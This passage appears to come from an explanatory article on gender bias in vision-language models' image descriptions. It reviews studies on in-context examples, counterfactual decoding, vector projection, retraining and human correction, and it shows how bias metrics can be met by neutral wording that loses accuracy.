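A developer can also put a few photographs with good descriptions into the prompt, before the photograph to be described. The model tends to imitate these examples, which researchers call in-context learning. Xiang and colleagues built a test framework, VL-BICLE, to measure how the gender of the people in the examples affects the output. They gave six open models up to eight examples that showed only men, only women, or equal numbers of both, or that were chosen at random. The models then captioned photographs or chose between "his" and "her" for the workers in VisoGender.

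The main measure is the gap between the error rates for men and for women:

$$\text{ER}_{m-f}=\frac{\text{errors on men}}{\text{photographs of men}}-\frac{\text{errors on women}}{\text{photographs of women}}.$$

A positive gap means more errors on men. Without any examples, the gaps in percentage points were:

| Model | COCO captions | Pronoun, worker alone | Pronoun, two people |
|---|---|---|---|
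| Qwen-VL | −0.9 | −2.9 | −8.9 |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | −0.1 | −27.5 | −45.4 |
| Idefics3 | −1.7 | −1.4 | −8.1 |
| Phi-3.5-vision | −0.1 | +13.0 | +35.9 |
| InternVL3.5 | 0.0 | −4.3 | −3.4 |
| Qwen3-VL | +0.2 | +2.9 | +3.6 |

All the caption gaps are below two points, while the pronoun gaps for two people range from about −45 to +36. One reason is that a caption without a gender word counts as correct, whereas the pronoun test always compares "his" with "her". Phi-3.5-vision named a gender in only 21 percent of its captions, so few of them could be marked wrong.

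Examples of one gender led the models to make more errors on the other. In photographs of a worker alone, eight examples of women moved MiniCPM's gap from −27.5 to +27.2. The test had 69 photographs of each gender, so the model went from 19 more mistakes on women to about 19 more on men. In the two-person photographs, Qwen-VL chose the wrong pronoun for 85.5 percent of the women after examples of men, and for 9.7 percent after examples of women. The first rate is far worse than guessing, which suggests the model was mostly repeating "his" from the examples. The effect on captions was much smaller, at most about 1.5 points for women.

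Using examples with equal numbers of women and men avoided the largest shifts but did not always improve on using no examples. Phi-3.5-vision's caption gap was −0.1 without examples and −0.8 with eight balanced ones. Choosing the examples most similar to the new photograph was no better. Two thirds of the available COCO examples showed men, and choosing by similarity gave Phi-3.5-vision a gap of about −2.3, close to the result when all the examples showed men.

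Ordinary quality scores don't reveal these shifts. CLIPScore measures how well a caption matches the picture, and BLEU-4 measures how many short word sequences it shares with human captions. When the eight examples given to Phi-3.5-vision changed from men to women, the model's gap moved from −1.9 to +2.1, while CLIPScore went from 32.0 to 31.7 and BLEU-4 from 35.8 to 36.4. The scores change little because a wrong gender affects only a word or two, and few captions contain one. If 2 percent of captions each lost five points, the average would drop by 0.1.

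Xiang and colleagues also replaced the example photographs with synthetic ones, which two image generators made from the original captions. The captions stayed the same. CLIPScore again hardly changed, but most models named gender less often. With eight examples of men, for instance, MiniCPM's rate fell from 89.5 percent with real photographs to 81.9 percent with synthetic ones.

To check whether this alone explained the drop in errors, Xiang and colleagues recalculated the gap using only captions that named a gender. The gap shrank in 24 of 32 comparisons, but by more than half a point in only two, and results often varied by more than half a point between sets of examples. The models may also have stopped naming gender in the hardest photographs, which would lower the error rate in the captions that still named one. Synthetic examples are easy to try, but the evidence for a real improvement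 is weak.

### Changing the word choice during generation

Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding, the method that Xiao and colleagues propose, intervenes each time the model chooses a word. It estimates what the model would write if the same picture showed someone of the other gender, then combines the two predictions:

1. Before any descriptions are needed, the researchers train simple classifiers to tell women from men using the vectors inside the part of the model that processes images. Each classifier provides a direction along which the vectors for women and men differ.
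2. For a new photograph, the method moves the vectors along this direction, away from the gender that the classifier detects. The photograph itself stays the same.
3. For each next word, the language model makes one prediction from the original vectors and one from the shifted vectors.
4. The method finds the layer where these predictions differ most, looking only at the middle and late layers, and combines the two predictions from that layer.
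5. It rules out any word that was less than a tenth as probable as the most likely word in the original prediction. This prevents the shifted vectors from introducing an implausible word.

The combination uses weights that depend on the probabilities, but changing how strongly they do so had almost no effect on the results. With equal weights, the combined probability of a word $w$ is proportional to the geometric mean of its two probabilities:

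$$p_{\text{combined}}(w)\propto\sqrt{p_{\text{original}}(w)\,p_{\text{shifted}}(w)}.$$

Suppose that, for a woman in a hospital tunic, a model gives "nurse" a probability of 60 percent, "doctor" 20 percent and "technician" 20 percent. With the shifted vectors, the probabilities are 30, 50 and 20 percent. The combined probabilities are about 45, 34 and 21 percent. For a man in the same tunic, the original and shifted predictions would ideally swap places, so the combined probabilities would be the same. However, the model would still name a job that the photograph does not show.

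When the models chose between two jobs, the method reduced the bias score from 23.2 to 7.9 for LLaVA-1.5, from 15.7 to 4.1 for Qwen3-VL and from 16.2 to 9.1 for InternVL2. Accuracy fell by 1.7 points for Qwen3-VL and rose slightly for the other two. The score measures the size of a difference but not its direction. In one example, a model gave "legal secretary" a probability of 94 percent for the original image and 77 percent for the version with the other gender. The method changed these probabilities to 76 and 82 percent, which made the difference smaller but also reversed it.

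Xiao and colleagues also tested descriptions of the VisBias photographs. The gap between women and men in how often stereotypical words appeared fell by 38 percent on average, and the gap in positive tone fell by about two thirds. Neither measure shows whether a description matches its photograph.

The paper's own example shows why this matters, though it is a single selected case. A model first described a female chief executive as attractive and wearing "a brown jacket and a white shirt". With the new method, it called her professional but said she was wearing "a pink and white outfit". At least one of these descriptions must be wrong about the clothes, and the change to pink does not affect the score. A tester who counted only stereotypical words would record the second description as an improvement.

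Generating 128 tokens takes 7.8 seconds with this method, compared with 5.5 seconds without it. The method also needs full access to the model, so users of most commercial chatbots cannot apply it. *ViD* (2026) describes another method that works without retraining and tries to counter language priors by strengthening the influence of the image. The paper reports a 14.7 percent reduction in gender bias on photographs from FACET.

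### Changing the model's internal vectors

Lin and colleagues developed BioPro to do what their instructions did poorly, which is to remove gender only when the photograph leaves it unclear. They took 5,000 matched pairs from SocialCounterfactuals and calculated the difference between the model's vectors for the two images in each pair. From these differences they found the few directions that best capture gender. If $U$ is a matrix with these directions as its columns, BioPro changes a vector $h$ to

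$$h'=h-UU^{\mathsf T}h,$$

which removes the part of $h$ that lies along them. It does this only if the photograph's gender signal is below a threshold. For LLaVA-1.5, the share of captions with a gender word fell from 36 to 23 percent for unclear photographs and from 80 to 69 percent for clear ones. Wording 1 of the instruction had almost the same effect on the unclear photographs but lowered the share for clear ones to 62 percent. BioPro is therefore somewhat more selective than an instruction, but it still removes gender from many captions that could include it.

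Finding out which part of a model to change is harder. In *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a photograph showed, say, a female nurse, then asked again with the other gender. While the model processed the question with the wrong gender, they replaced part of one layer's activations (the vectors it had calculated) with those from the question with the right gender. A large change in the answer meant the model was sensitive to that layer. In LLaVA-1.5, replacing activations in the late layers of the language model changed the answer most.

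These layers are not necessarily the best ones to change. Zhao and colleagues weakened the weights in six layers of the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, one layer at a time. Layer 16 of the language model had the second-largest effect of the six when they replaced activations, but weakening it changed the bias score by only 0.003. Weakening any of three image layers, which had smaller effects in the first test, changed the score by 0.16 to 0.18. They report a correlation of 0.33 between the two tests, but their published values for the six layers give about −0.18. Six layers are too few to estimate a correlation, but layer 16 shows that a highly sensitive layer can be a poor target.

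The large changes from the image layers may not be improvements. Zhao and colleagues warn that a model with a damaged image encoder may answer "no" to everything, and they did not test whether it could still recognise what the photographs showed. The score is also difficult to interpret because its formula averages the probability of "yes" to questions with the wrong gender, yet the researchers treat an increase as a reduction in bias.

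### Retraining and human correction

*Revealing and Reducing Gender Biases in Vision and Language Assistants (VLAs)* compared several remedies in five open models, using yes-or-no questions about personality traits, skills and jobs. Besides adding instructions, the researchers tried:

- Prompt tuning: training 20 extra vectors that go in front of every prompt.
- Pruning: removing parts of the language model that affect gender bias more than general performance.
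- Full fine-tuning: retraining all the main layers of the language model.
- LoRA fine-tuning: training small additional matrices while leaving the original weights unchanged.

The table shows the percentage of traits, skills and jobs for which the answers differed significantly between women and men, and the average score on MMBench, a general test of image understanding.

| Method | Traits | Skills | Jobs | MMBench |
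|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 86 | 48 | 56 | 60 |
| Added instructions | 80 | 40 | 41 | 53 |
| Prompt tuning | 14 | 2 | 15 | 24 |
| Pruning 10 percent | 54 | 40 | 33 | 38 |
| Full fine-tuning | 38 | 18 | 29 | 45 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 56 | 22 | 38 | 54 |

Prompt tuning removed most of the measured differences but made the models much worse at understanding images. Girrbach and colleagues recommend fine-tuning as the best compromise, with LoRA as the more cautious option. However, results for individual models varied widely from the average. Fine-tuning removed nearly all the differences for skills and jobs in InternVL2-8B, the most biased of the five models, but increased bias in LLaVA-1.5-13B, the least biased.

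All the trained methods except pruning aim for the same target, and pruning uses it to choose what to remove. They minimise

$$|p(\text{yes})-0.5|+|p(\text{no})-0.5|,$$

which is lowest when "yes" and "no" are equally likely. The researchers chose this target because the models rarely gave "unsure" a high probability to begin with. A model that reached it would treat women and men equally, but when asked whether someone is a nurse, it would say "yes" half the time whatever the picture showed. The better answer to such a question is "unsure". The study also did not test whether the retrained models wrote better descriptions.

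Balanced training images address the source of the problem more directly. A developer can add photographs of women and men in the same roles and similar clothes, or generate matched pairs for training. Xiao and colleagues point out that collecting such data and retraining a model are expensive. Equal numbers of women and men are not enough if the backgrounds differ between them or the captions contain guesses about people's jobs.

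People can correct descriptions without access to the model, but every description adds work. Correction by hand is practical for a museum's website or a set of training captions, but not for private chats, and a blind user cannot do it alone. Human caption writers invented the bosses and mothers in Van Miltenburg's examples, so editors may make the same mistake and need to name the visible evidence for each claim, not just check that it sounds plausible.

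### How to judge a fix

A model can pass many bias tests by saying "person" every time. It never uses the wrong gender word, so its error rate is zero for women and for men, and so is the gap between them. The following invented results for 500 women and 500 men show how even a partial move in this direction can look like a success:

| Version | Women: right, wrong, neutral | Men: right, wrong, neutral | Gap (men − women) | Wrong when gender is named: women, men |
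|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | 440, 40, 20 | 470, 10, 20 | −6.0 points | 8.3%, 2.1% |
| Mostly neutral | 44, 4, 452 | 47, 1, 452 | −0.6 points | 8.3%, 2.1% |
| More accurate | 475, 5, 20 | 476, 4, 20 | −0.2 points | 1.0%, 0.8% |

The mostly neutral version reduces the gap by 90 percent, but when it does name a gender, it is exactly as unreliable as before. Whether neutral wording is better depends partly on what blind users want from the description, but a tester should not mistake it for greater accuracy.

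Lin and colleagues designed a score to detect this. It combines the percentage of captions with a gender word for unclear photographs, $B_n$, with the change in that percentage for clear ones, $B_e$:

$$\sqrt{B_n^2+\left(B_e-B_e^{\text{original}}\right)^2}.$$

A lower score is better. LLaVA-1.5 scored 36 without any fix, and would score 80 if its captions always used "person." The two instructions raised LLaVA-NeXT's score from 16 to 25 and 35, while BioPro lowered it only to 15. The score also exposed a problem with LIBRA, a method by Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia for correcting gender bias in finished captions. LIBRA raised the share of LLaVA-1.5's captions that named a gender in unclear photographs from 36 to 64 percent. The score does not measure whether gender words are correct, so a tester still needs separate error rates.

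Neutral wording can also affect women and men differently. Xiang and colleagues reported that, without examples, Idefics3 named a gender in 82 percent of its captions of women and 65 percent of its captions of men. For Qwen3-VL, the figures were 83 and 72 percent. The models may treat men as the default and mention gender mainly when the person is a woman. Gender may also have been easier to see in the photographs of women, who fill more of the picture in COCO.

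A text-only study at the University of Washington found a more extreme imbalance. The researchers asked six language models to continue a story in which an animal says it must go somewhere, such as a river or a shop. Across 23,800 stories, 57 percent of the animals were neutral or had no stated gender, 41 percent were male and 2 percent were female, according to UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026). The study, *Neutrality Bites* (2026), counted 513 stories with a female animal and 9,673 with a male one, so females made up only about 5 percent of the animals with a gender.

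Melanie Walsh, the senior author, suspects that AI companies have "basically erased female animal characters" by using neutral wording to avoid bias. The researchers could not confirm this because they could not look inside most of the models. The imbalance was less strong in Olmo 3, the most neutral model, where about 22 percent of the animals with a gender were female. The percentages do not carry over to photographs, because a story has no picture to show who the character is. But the study shows that neutral wording can hide a male default, so a tester should count women and men separately among the outputs that name a gender.

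The same loophole exists for clothing and jobs. A chatbot that stops mentioning clothes will never invent a dress, and one that never names a job will also leave it out when a readable badge shows it. The test of a fix therefore has to measure what the descriptions lose as well as which errors disappear:

1. Use new photographs that played no part in designing or adjusting the fix, preferably from a different collection. Include people whose gender is clear, people whose gender viewers cannot tell, and matched pairs. Run the original and the changed chatbot on all of them with the same prompts.
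2. Repeat the clothing test for dresses, suits and other garments, and check that the chatbot still reports the clothes people are wearing.
3. Count all hallucinated details per description and per object mentioned, because a fix may remove a stereotypical necklace and add a different error.
4. Repeat the role test on the matched pairs. Check both the gap between women and men and the total number of unsupported jobs.
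5. Count how often the chatbot names a gender, separately for women, for men and for people whose gender is unclear.
6. Report accuracy for women and for men, not just the gap. If a chatbot is wrong about 20 percent of women and 5 percent of men, a change that makes it wrong about 20 percent of both closes the gap without helping anyone.

Before running the test, the developer should set a limit on acceptable losses, such as a drop of at most two percentage points in correctly reported garments. The fix succeeds if invented clothes and unsupported jobs become less common, accuracy does not fall for women or for men, and losses stay within the limit.
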